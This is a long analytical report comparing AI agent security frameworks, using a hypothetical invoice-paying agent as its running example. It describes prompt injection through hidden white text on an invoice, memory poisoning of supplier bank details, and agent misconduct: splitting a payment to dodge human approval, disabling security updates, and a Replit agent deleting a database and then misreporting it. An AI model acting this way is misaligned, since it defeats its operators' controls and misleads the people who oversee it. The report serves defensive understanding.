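# Why enterprise AI security frameworks converge and what their shared blind spots are

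## What an AI security framework is and who publishes them

An AI security framework is a published document that organises the security risks of AI systems, attacks on them, or defences in a form that other organisations can apply. Standards bodies, governments, industry groups, software vendors and academics have issued dozens since 2023. Some are ranked lists of ten risks, some are long hierarchical catalogues, and others are management standards that outside auditors can certify companies against. The early ones dealt mainly with chatbots and the large language models (LLMs) behind them, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Since 2025, publishers have turned to AI agents.

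### AI agents and the invoice example

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and permissions so that it can take actions over many steps, not only produce text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes how the parts fit together. A model interprets the situation and picks the next action. It is connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and the system runs without continuous human intervention.

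Suppose a manufacturer builds such an agent for its accounts department. Suppliers email their invoices. The agent reads each one, compares it with the purchase order and, if the two match, pays it through the company's bank. It can pay up to €10,000 on its own, and a clerk approves anything larger. It also keeps notes on every supplier, including bank details and past disputes, and consults them when that supplier writes again.

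If the model could only write summaries, a fraudulent invoice would at worst produce a misleading one, and the fraudster would still have to fool a clerk. With the payment tool, the model can send money before anyone has read the invoice. Memory can prolong the harm, because one false account number in the supplier notes misdirects every later payment to that supplier, including payments for legitimate invoices. The agent's permissions determine how much money can be lost, and a payment limit is no real limit if the agent can raise it.

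The Five Eyes agencies describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for cases where someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

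### Threat models, controls and two ways to go wrong

A threat model states what a defender wants to protect, from whom or what, and what that adversary or failure can do. For the invoice agent, the defender might want to protect the company's money and its suppliers' bank details from an outsider who has no login but can email any number of invoices containing any text. If the adversary is instead a dishonest clerk who can instruct the agent directly, a filter on incoming email is of little use.

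A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include the clerk's approval of large payments, the €10,000 cap and the log of the agent's actions. Whether a control works depends on the threat model, as the legitimate-looking logs in the procurement scenario show.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. A fraudster could add a line to the invoice in white type, which a clerk wouldn't see, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs no verification. This can work because an LLM reads its operator's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which part has authority.

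A misaligned agent pursues aims or takes actions its operator did not intend, without an attacker directing it. Suppose the manufacturer instructs its agent to minimise late-payment fees, and an €18,000 invoice falls due while the clerk is on holiday. The agent pays it in two instalments of €9,000. Each payment is within the cap and the company owes no fee, but the agent has bypassed the approval step. This is specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require reboots.

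### What each kind of framework is for

The best-known risk lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that OWASP's Top 10 lists are meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff decide what to fix first. The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the third edition of its list for LLM applications, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than its task needs.

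In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario). Several of its ten entries directly describe the invoice agent's problems. The white text is an example of "Agent Goal Hijack", and the false account number in the notes is an example of "Memory & Context Poisoning". If the agent wrote the clerk a polished but wrong justification for a large payment, that would be "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". The list grew out of a longer OWASP taxonomy, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025.

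An attack catalogue is more detailed and follows the attacker's work from start to finish. The standard one is *ATLAS* (2020) from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS lists techniques under 16 tactics, which are attacker goals such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Every tactic's description begins "The adversary is", and each technique has a maturity rating of "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to a threat matrix that MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched under its present name in 2021. ATLAS also includes mitigations, according to MITRE CTID, the organisation's threat-defence centre, so the CyberDefenders glossary slightly oversimplifies when it describes ATLAS as an account of what attackers do and not of which controls to buy.

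MITRE later extended ATLAS to cover agents. Zenity, which sells agent security, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques. Cunningham (2026) reports a further round of techniques, mitigations and case studies from MITRE's work with industry.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a more academic counterpart, which classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its newest edition, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for public comment until 18 December. Hamin wrote it with four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the company ElevenLabs. It succeeds NIST's AI 100-2 series. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks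 on agentic systems and indexes them separately.

A threat-modelling method is a procedure for applying the general knowledge in lists and catalogues to one particular system. One such method, MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model through data, agent software and infrastructure up to the surrounding ecosystem of other agents. An analyst asks what could go wrong at each layer, then how a failure in one layer could spread to another. The manufacturer would end up with a document about its own invoice agent, including the supplier notes and bank connection.

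Risk-management standards address the organisation more than the AI system. NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 as a voluntary framework for organisations of every size and sector. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls. A company that follows it would name someone responsible for the invoice agent and assess the risks, but would not find a figure for the payment cap in it. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the core text. A notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) gives as one reason a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns agents.

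NIST is also extending its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the December 2025 draft as an overlay on the existing framework, with three focus areas: "Secure", "Detect" and "Thwart". The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the project's status as reviewing comments.

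The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike with the AI RMF, a company can obtain a certificate for it. The certificate shows that the company runs a management system for AI, with assigned roles, reviews and records, but not that the invoice agent would ignore white text.

Vendors publish their own frameworks. Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 and extended it to agents in October 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content, to combine what ATLAS, NIST and OWASP each cover in part. It distinguishes AI security, which protects systems from misuse and compromise and keeps them accountable, from AI safety, which concerns whether systems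 behave reliably and in line with human values. Under this distinction, the white text is a security problem and the split payment looks more like a safety problem, although both defeat the same approval procedure. Companies that sell security products also sponsor and help write some of the community frameworks.

Government guidance carries no certificate either, but it comes from bodies with access to intelligence and some influence over regulators. The Five Eyes document sorts agent risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) and gives practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent and much of what companies now want agents to do.

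A second government document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) from NIST, NSA and CISA, is for a narrower audience of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though its practices may also suit companies that deploy them. It includes familiar controls, such as limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, and a definition of an agent incident that involves no attacker.

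Academics publish taxonomy-and-architecture papers, which classify threats, describe a layered defense against them, or both. For example, a paper might sort the invoice agent's dangers by whether they enter through the model, the memory or the tools, and then propose a checkpoint at each boundary. Unlike ATLAS or the OWASP lists, these papers usually have no institution to update them.

"Super intelligence" in recent US titles means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). NIST has renamed its topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's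 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### The main frameworks, 2023 to November 2026

Two OWASP publications from the autumn of 2026 are closer to engineering guidance than to risk lists. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard to the project. The standard deals with enforcing limits while an agent runs. The project's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* guides builders and defenders on architecture, identity, runtime protection and testing.

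| Framework | Publisher | Date and current version | Kind | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | October 2020; version 2026.07 | Attack catalogue | Security analysts, red teams |
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | January 2023; under revision | Risk-management framework | Any organisation |
| SAIF | Google | June 2023; extended to agents October 2025 | Vendor framework | Companies building or deploying AI |
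| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | 2023; third edition August 2026 | Risk list | Developers, architects, security teams |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 | Certifiable management standard | Organisations that provide or use AI |
| MAESTRO | Cloud Security Alliance | February 2025 | Threat-modelling method | Security architects |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, led by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | December 2025 | Risk list | Builders and defenders of agents |
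| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco, by Chang and colleagues | December 2025 | Vendor framework | Security, development and compliance teams |
| Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | NIST | December 2025; still a draft | Risk-management profile | Organisations using the Cybersecurity Framework |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies | May 2026 | Government guidance | Government, critical infrastructure, industry |
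| Agent Control Standard | OWASP GenAI Security Project | September 2026 | Control standard | Teams running agents |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026; version 1.0 | Government guidance | Organisations training or evaluating agents |
| Adversarial Machine Learning | NIST, by Hamin and co-authors | November 2026; draft | Attack taxonomy | Those who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI |
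| Securing Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | November 2026; version 2 | Engineering guide | Developers, architects, defenders |

### How enterprises use them

Before the invoice agent goes live, the manufacturer's security team would normally hold a design review. Someone diagrams the system, and the group goes through a risk list or catalogue to decide which entries apply and which control addresses each. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports from consulting work that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or reduce the review to ticking boxes, and suggests using ATLAS to support threat modelling. Testers can then use the same entries as a test plan. For "Memory & Context Poisoning", for example, a tester would try to get a false account number into the supplier notes.

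Audits come later and require evidence. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* names documenting risk for auditors and boards as one use of the two lists. Regulators also write frameworks for their own inspectors. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in payments. Its components cover permitted use, human oversight, vendor risk and internal audit. A bank with an invoice agent could expect questions on each. Regulators can also give force to voluntary documents. KPMG (2026) expects that they may treat NIST's draft cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for diligence.

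If the manufacturer buys its agent instead of building it, it can use the frameworks in its procurement questionnaire. It asks whether the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or which of OWASP's agentic risks the vendor has tested for and how. It is hard to establish how often buyers insist on this. Explore Agentic, an unsigned online guide, says that a vendor without an AI RMF programme gets no US federal contract, but it gives no figures, and NIST describes the framework as voluntary.

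A vendor with many customers may receive several such questionnaires, each based on a different framework. To reduce repeated work, publishers issue crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework's categories to another's. NIST has one for the AI RMF, and OWASP released its own in September 2026, linking its guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. With a good crosswalk, the vendor can test its agent once against hidden text in an invoice and enter the result under several headings.

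## How far the frameworks agree

A crosswalk saves a vendor work only if the categories it joins mean roughly the same thing. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Each link shows only that someone judged two entries to be related, so the number of links doesn't measure how far the frameworks agree. Measuring agreement requires deciding what kind to look for and then comparing the entries themselves.

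### Four kinds of convergence

Convergence is growing agreement between frameworks, and it comes in four kinds. Category convergence means that frameworks name the same risks, and control convergence means that they recommend the same defences. Form convergence means that publishers choose the same type of document, such as a top-ten list or a matrix of attacker goals and techniques. Source convergence means that frameworks rely on the same earlier documents, incidents or experts.

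Frameworks can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the others. Cisco's framework and MITRE ATLAS are more alike in structure than in their categories. Chang and colleagues arranged Cisco's framework by level of detail, from objectives through techniques to procedures, much as MITRE arranges ATLAS. But Cisco's framework has an entry for attacks on messages between agents, and the ATLAS version from the same autumn had none.

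In the Five Eyes guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend the OWASP and ATLAS taxonomies for threat modelling but sort the risks into five groups of their own. They also warn that existing frameworks, such as ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list, concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend logging, but only the agencies give poor accountability its own risk category.

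When two frameworks list the same risks, their agreement is some evidence that the risks are real, but it is weaker evidence if the same people advised both. OWASP, Cisco and ATLAS are not three independent sources. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name Hyrum Anderson of Cisco among the OWASP list's expert reviewers, along with Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS.

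### The categories

OWASP's list for agents has ten categories. The definitions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from a month after the launch.

1. Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads and so changes what it is trying to do.
2. Tool Misuse & Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool, within its permissions, in a harmful way.
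3. Identity & Privilege Abuse: the agent inherits or passes on credentials that carry more authority than the task needs.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: the agent loads a tool, prompt, model or outside agent that someone has tampered with.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs harmful code in the course of a task.
6. Memory & Context Poisoning: false content in the agent's memory or document store misleads it later.
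7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
8. Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through linked agents and grows as it goes.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person approves something harmful because the agent sounded convincing.
10. Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its purpose, through compromise or drift, and becomes a kind of malicious insider.

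The five groups in the Five Eyes guidance are broader than OWASP's categories. Privilege risks come from excessive access and from stolen or faked agent identities. Design and configuration risks include permission checks that run only at startup. Behaviour risks cover specification gaming, deception, unforeseen abilities and manipulation by attackers. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and third-party components. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted or which of several agents made a mistake. The agencies group risks by where they come from, while OWASP groups them mostly by what goes wrong, so one OWASP category can include risks from several of the agencies' groups.

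Four more frameworks complete the comparison. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS is the fairest to use because it is the closest in time to the OWASP list. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 46 subtechniques in that version, including a new one for poisoning an agent's context. MITRE has since added more agent techniques, so the current catalogue may match better. For MAESTRO, the comparison uses the threats listed under its seven layers and those listed across layers. For Cisco, it uses the taxonomy in the appendix.

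The last is *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which identifies 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to tools. The paper has the form of an academic taxonomy but comes from Vulcan Research, AIFT, not a university. The researchers searched the protocol's specification for things an attacker could control, compared the candidates with existing frameworks, and dropped those for which they found no documented attack in a laboratory or in use. They then sorted the rest into five groups by the remedy each needs. The comparison draws on the descriptions of those groups and on the paper's table of individual threats, whose entries include token theft and command injection.

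### The crosswalk

In the table, "direct" means the other framework has one or more entries for the same failure. "Partial" means it covers only part of the failure or covers it in a different setting. The scores are this report's own and do not come from the publishers' mappings.

| OWASP category | Five Eyes | ATLAS 5.0.0 | MAESTRO | Cisco | MCP-38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Direct: malicious exploitation | Direct: prompt injection | Direct: goal manipulation | Direct: goal hijacking | Direct: goal hijacking, prompt injection |
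| Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Direct: tool use | Direct: agent tool invocation | Direct: tool misuse | Direct: tool exploitation | Direct: harmful chaining of tools |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Direct: privilege risks | Partial: credential theft | Direct: identity attack, privilege escalation | Direct: privilege compromise | Direct: confused deputy, token theft |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Direct: third-party components | Direct: AI supply chain compromise | Direct: supply chain attacks | Direct: supply chain compromise | Direct: tool squatting, altered tools |
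| Unexpected Code Execution | Partial: malicious scripts | Partial: command interpreter | Partial: input validation attacks | Direct: code execution, unsafe execution | Direct: command injection |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Partial: untrusted context | Direct: context poisoning | Partial: compromised retrieval | Direct: memory injection, memory corruption | Partial: poisoned tool descriptions |
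| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Direct: communication | None | Direct: channel attack, impersonation | Direct: communication compromise | Partial: replay attacks |
| Cascading Failures | Direct: orchestration | None | Partial: goal misalignment cascades | None | None |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Partial: deceptive behaviour | Partial: manipulated output | Partial: impersonation | Partial: misleading content | Partial: consent fatigue |
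| Rogue Agents | Direct: rogue agents, goal misalignment | Partial: altered configuration | Partial: compromised agents | Partial: rogue agent introduction | Partial: goal drift |
| Direct matches | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Direct matches, strict reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 50 cells, 28 are direct matches, 18 are partial matches and 4 are empty. Goal hijacking, tool misuse and supply chain attacks match directly in all five frameworks, and identity abuse does in four. In all four risks, an outsider reaches the agent through text, tools, components or credentials. The frameworks agree less on failures that emerge between agents, or between an agent and a person. Cascading failures account for three of the four empty cells, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation has no direct match.

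The table also overstates how far the frameworks agree, because it starts from OWASP's ten categories and so omits any risk they don't cover. None of the ten corresponds to the agencies' accountability group, or to the objectives Cisco lists for stealing a model or deceiving a physical sensor.

### Where the matching required judgement

If a direct match required a single entry to cover essentially all of OWASP's definition, the number of direct matches would fall from 28 to 13, although 46 of the 50 cells would still show some overlap. MCP-38 would lose all five of its direct matches because its entries are narrower by design. ATLAS would keep only its direct match for tool misuse. Its supply chain technique, for example, deals mainly with models, data and software, and less with tools that an agent picks up while running.

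The Five Eyes guidance would lose three of its matches with OWASP's categories. The agencies discuss hijacking in the same passage as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Their text on tools is mainly about tools that mislead the agent, and an agent that misuses a sound tool appears in a scenario elsewhere. They also divide what OWASP calls "Rogue Agents" into compromised agents, which they cover under structure, and goal misalignment, which they cover under behaviour. MAESTRO and Cisco would each lose two matches, because they split an OWASP category between entries.

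Matching by name would have given worse results. Cisco's "Rogue Agent Introduction" sounds like OWASP's "Rogue Agents", but it covers an attacker planting an agent in the system, while OWASP's category also includes agents that go wrong through drift. Matching by number would be no more reliable, because Chang and colleagues use the label AITech-1.3 for "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the body of their paper and for "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix.

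OWASP's own definitions are also somewhat open to interpretation. Sotiropoulos's explanation of how cascading failures happen uses nearly the same words as the slide on memory poisoning. The match above therefore relies on a shorter definition elsewhere in the deck, which describes a fault that spreads across linked agents.

Shen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the "rug pull", a threat in which a tool behaves well until a company has approved it and then changes. They found that it falls under several of OWASP's agent categories but matches no single one precisely. Two vendors who test for rug pulls could therefore honestly report their results under different categories.

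### The controls

Controls are harder to compare because some frameworks hardly discuss them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that Cisco's first release does not fully map controls to its objectives. ATLAS 5.0.0 has 26 mitigations, but many are for machine learning in general, and in MAESTRO the analyst chooses the controls. The second table therefore covers four documents. It uses the page of key mitigations in Sotiropoulos's slides for OWASP, and the remedies given for the five groups in MCP-38.

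| Control | Five Eyes | OWASP | Cisco | MCP-38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Direct | Direct | Partial | Partial |
| Separate agent identity | Direct | Partial | None | Partial |
| Sandboxing | Direct | Direct | Direct | Partial |
| Logging | Direct | Direct | Partial | Partial |
| Human approval | Direct | Direct | None | None |
| Input filtering | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
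| Means of shutting the agent down | Partial | None | None | None |

Of the table's 28 cells, 14 are direct, 8 partial and 6 empty. The Five Eyes agencies and OWASP agree closely, and the other two documents agree with them mostly on filtering and isolation. Least privilege means giving the invoice agent only the access it needs to pay invoices. Sandboxing means running the agent where its mistakes cannot affect other systems. MCP-38 counts as partial on sandboxing because it recommends isolating untrusted text from instructions, which is a different kind of isolation.

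Input filtering is the only control with a direct match in all four frameworks, but that agreement doesn't show how well it works. ASD's ACSC and its partners say only that strong input controls can partially mitigate many common risks.

The documents differ on human approval more than its reputation suggests. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Shen and colleagues treat approval dialogs as part of the attack surface. One threat they list is consent fatigue, in which a user who has seen too many requests stops reading them.

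The frameworks agree least about how to stop an agent. The Five Eyes agencies recommend live interruption, limits that cut off long-running tasks, and defaults that make an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. Those defaults depend on the agent noticing that it is uncertain, and the agencies do not describe a dedicated shutdown control that works whatever the agent does. Sotiropoulos's page lists rate limits and segmentation, which slow or contain an agent without switching it off. The page is a selection of key mitigations, so the omission suggests that shutdown controls were not among the first things OWASP's co-lead thought to mention, but it is not evidence that OWASP opposes them.

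### Identity as a test case

Agent identity looks like a clear case of frameworks converging on the same control. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still asking the public basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents. By August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) had argued for a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October as the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorization. Industry groups and the Five Eyes agencies also want each agent to have its own identity.

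The sources differ on what an agent's identity should be tied to. NIST ties an agent's identifiers, credentials and entitlements to the user or system operating it. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. ASD's ACSC and its partners tie identities to authorised roles in a registry, and separately ask agents to prove they are running unmodified code. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens tied to a workflow.

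These designs behave differently when the supplier updates the invoice agent's model. If the agent's identity depends only on the company that operates it, the agent can keep paying invoices with a model nobody there has tested. If the identity depends on a signature of the model, the old credentials stop working, and someone has to approve the new version before the agent can pay invoices again. The company would answer "yes" in both cases if a questionnaire only covered whether the agent has a unique identity.

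### Where the frameworks disagree

The frameworks differ most visibly in their level of detail. The Five Eyes agencies have five groups, OWASP has ten categories, and Cisco has 112 subtechniques. Shen and colleagues argue that a coarse label such as "prompt injection" doesn't help when the attacks it covers need different countermeasures. The hidden text on an invoice and a misleading description of the payment tool both inject instructions, but the first calls for separating documents from commands and the second for checking the tool before installing it. But a board deciding whether to buy the agent would get little from 112 subtechniques.

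Publishers sometimes overstate the differences between frameworks. When Chang and colleagues scored several frameworks' coverage on seven dimensions, they gave Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "No" on multi-agent systems and tools. But ATLAS 5.0.0, published earlier that autumn, already included techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. A "Partial", which they gave OWASP and NIST on that dimension, would have been fairer.

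A deeper disagreement is whether agents need a new security discipline. ASD's ACSC and its partners regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, which organisations should handle within established cyber security frameworks. NIST leans the same way on identity, since many uses of agents fit existing methods for delegating a person's access to a digital tool. But the Coalition for Secure AI holds that traditional identity management fails for agents because it assumes long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. Shen and colleagues call attacks through tool descriptions structurally new, with no direct equivalent in classical software security.

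The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and Sotiropoulos, who stresses what is new, still recommends least privilege and separation of duties. Much of the dispute is about who in a company should be responsible for agents. If agents are ordinary IT, the manufacturer's existing identity team can issue the invoice agent's credentials and its existing auditors can review them. Treating agents as ordinary IT seems right for most of the controls in the second table, but it is less convincing for input filtering, because conventional software does not follow instructions in the documents it processes.

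The frameworks also rank autonomy differently. OWASP's general principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Sotiropoulos rates the risk of eight types of deployment by their architecture. Assistants built into a vendor's product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, rate "Low", a single agent built in-house rates "Medium-High", and networks of agents from different organisations rate "Critical". The Five Eyes agencies instead rank an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and would increase its independence gradually as operators gain experience.

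The results can differ a good deal. A built-in assistant that can send payments would sit near the bottom of the OWASP scale and near the top of the agencies' ranking. Sotiropoulos's own examples are evidence against treating the lower end of the OWASP scale as safe. His example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made Copilot send out private data without the victim clicking on anything. His example of a rogue agent is a Replit coding tool that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. He rates such tools "Low-Medium". He labels the scale "risk complexity", so a low rating does not mean that losses will be small, but a hurried buyer could easily read it that way.

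### The precedent of AI ethics guidelines

AI ethics guidelines overlap in a similar way. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a review of 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. They coded the text and grouped the results into eleven principles. Five appeared in more than half the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, and no principle appeared in all 84.

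The study found that guidelines using the same words disagreed substantially about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. In some guidelines, transparency meant publishing source code or information about data, and in others it meant explaining a decision to the person affected. A count of principles would have recorded these guidelines as agreeing.

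"Agent identity" now works much as "transparency" did then, and "Rogue Agents" may be worse, since it does not refer to the same threat in every framework that uses it. But many security categories have the advantage of describing an event a tester can try to cause. Two analysts may disagree about where "Memory & Context Poisoning" ends, but they can still plant a false account number in the supplier notes and see whether the agent pays that account.

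## Common problems, common ancestry and institutional pressure

Several publishers list memory poisoning, possibly because attackers use it, because computer security has dealt with tampered data for decades, or because the people who write frameworks read and review one another's work. All three explanations can be true at once, but they affect how much confidence the publishers' agreement deserves.

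The three explanations are hard to tell apart. The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens caution that political and economic accounts of how organisations behave sometimes cannot be distinguished empirically from institutional ones. For example, OWASP and Cisco would both list supply chain attacks under any of the three explanations, so the fact that they do doesn't help us choose between them, and a useful test needs a prediction that could turn out false.

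### Independent discovery

The simplest explanation for the convergence is that the risks are real. Agents from different companies have the same basic parts, so they tend to fail in the same ways, and competent people who study the failures will sort them into similar categories. If this explanation is right, the categories should change with evidence from incidents and experiments. A new kind of failure should produce a new category, and a risk that rarely causes harm should move down the lists or off them.

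OWASP came close to running this test in 2026. Hundreds of practitioners had voted on what belonged in earlier editions of its LLM list. For the third edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, the project's classifiers found 6,639 detailed enough to sort, and Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, said it had never before had enough data to use in the decision. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, gives the weights as three-quarters for the vote and one-quarter for the incidents.

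The practitioner vote matched the incident record on some entries but differed sharply on two others. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project quotes Bargury, of Zenity, as saying that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this entry. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false output credible enough for a person or another program to act on, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and rose only from ninth to seventh.

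OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defenders' efforts: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may well be right, but it makes the ranking very hard to refute, because both high and low counts can then be taken to support it. Counting attempted attacks, or comparing companies with strong and weak defences, would help distinguish a well-defended risk from a small one. The count may also be low because some cases are recorded under their consequences. If hidden text makes an agent leak customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the case as disclosure of sensitive information.

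The incident data changed the order of the list, but all ten categories of the 2025 edition remain in the 2026 edition. OWASP broadened one of them, "System Prompt Leakage", and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". If prompt injection, which ranks first, would have missed a top ten based on incidents, then at least ten other candidates had stronger incident records. The list has room for only nine of them, so OWASP left out at least one.

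Fewer incidents are documented for agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present their ten agent categories as a response to incidents and say these "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident or exploit for six of the ten, including EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent program, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Sotiropoulos later illustrated those four with scenarios. In one, someone poisons an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that "policy requirements were verified", and a finance employee therefore approves a fraudulent supplier payment. The scenario is plausible and could happen with the invoice agent, but it is not a documented incident.

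The frameworks agree more on the six categories with named cases, which match directly in 20 of 30 crosswalk cells, than on the four without, which match directly in 8 of 20. This slightly favours independent discovery. With only ten categories, though, one or two can change the result. Identity abuse is also an exception, since it has no named case but four of the five other frameworks match it directly.

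### Concepts inherited from conventional security

Another explanation is that many of the people who write AI security frameworks previously worked in conventional computer security, and people tend to describe new problems with the concepts they already have. They would then produce similar lists even if none of them had studied an agent failure. If so, risks with a counterpart in older security should appear early and in much the same terms across frameworks, while other risks should appear late, receive less attention, or be described as a type of attack.

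MITRE explicitly modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) note this link in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* and argue that most current frameworks inherit four assumptions: that software follows a predictable path, that a clear boundary separates trusted from untrusted parts, that each run starts afresh, and that defenders can recognise hostile input. None of these holds for the invoice agent. It may handle the same invoice differently on two occasions, it reads outsiders' text alongside its own instructions, it keeps notes between runs, and defenders may be unable to tell whether a sentence about a change of bank is honest or fraudulent.

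Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Unpredictable behaviour was the least covered of their nine threat groups, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale, where they had expected at least 2. Common ancestry would lead us to expect this result, but their method also made it more likely. They used generative AI to propose threats and required it to explain why each differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented, so the list would contain many threats that older frameworks lack.

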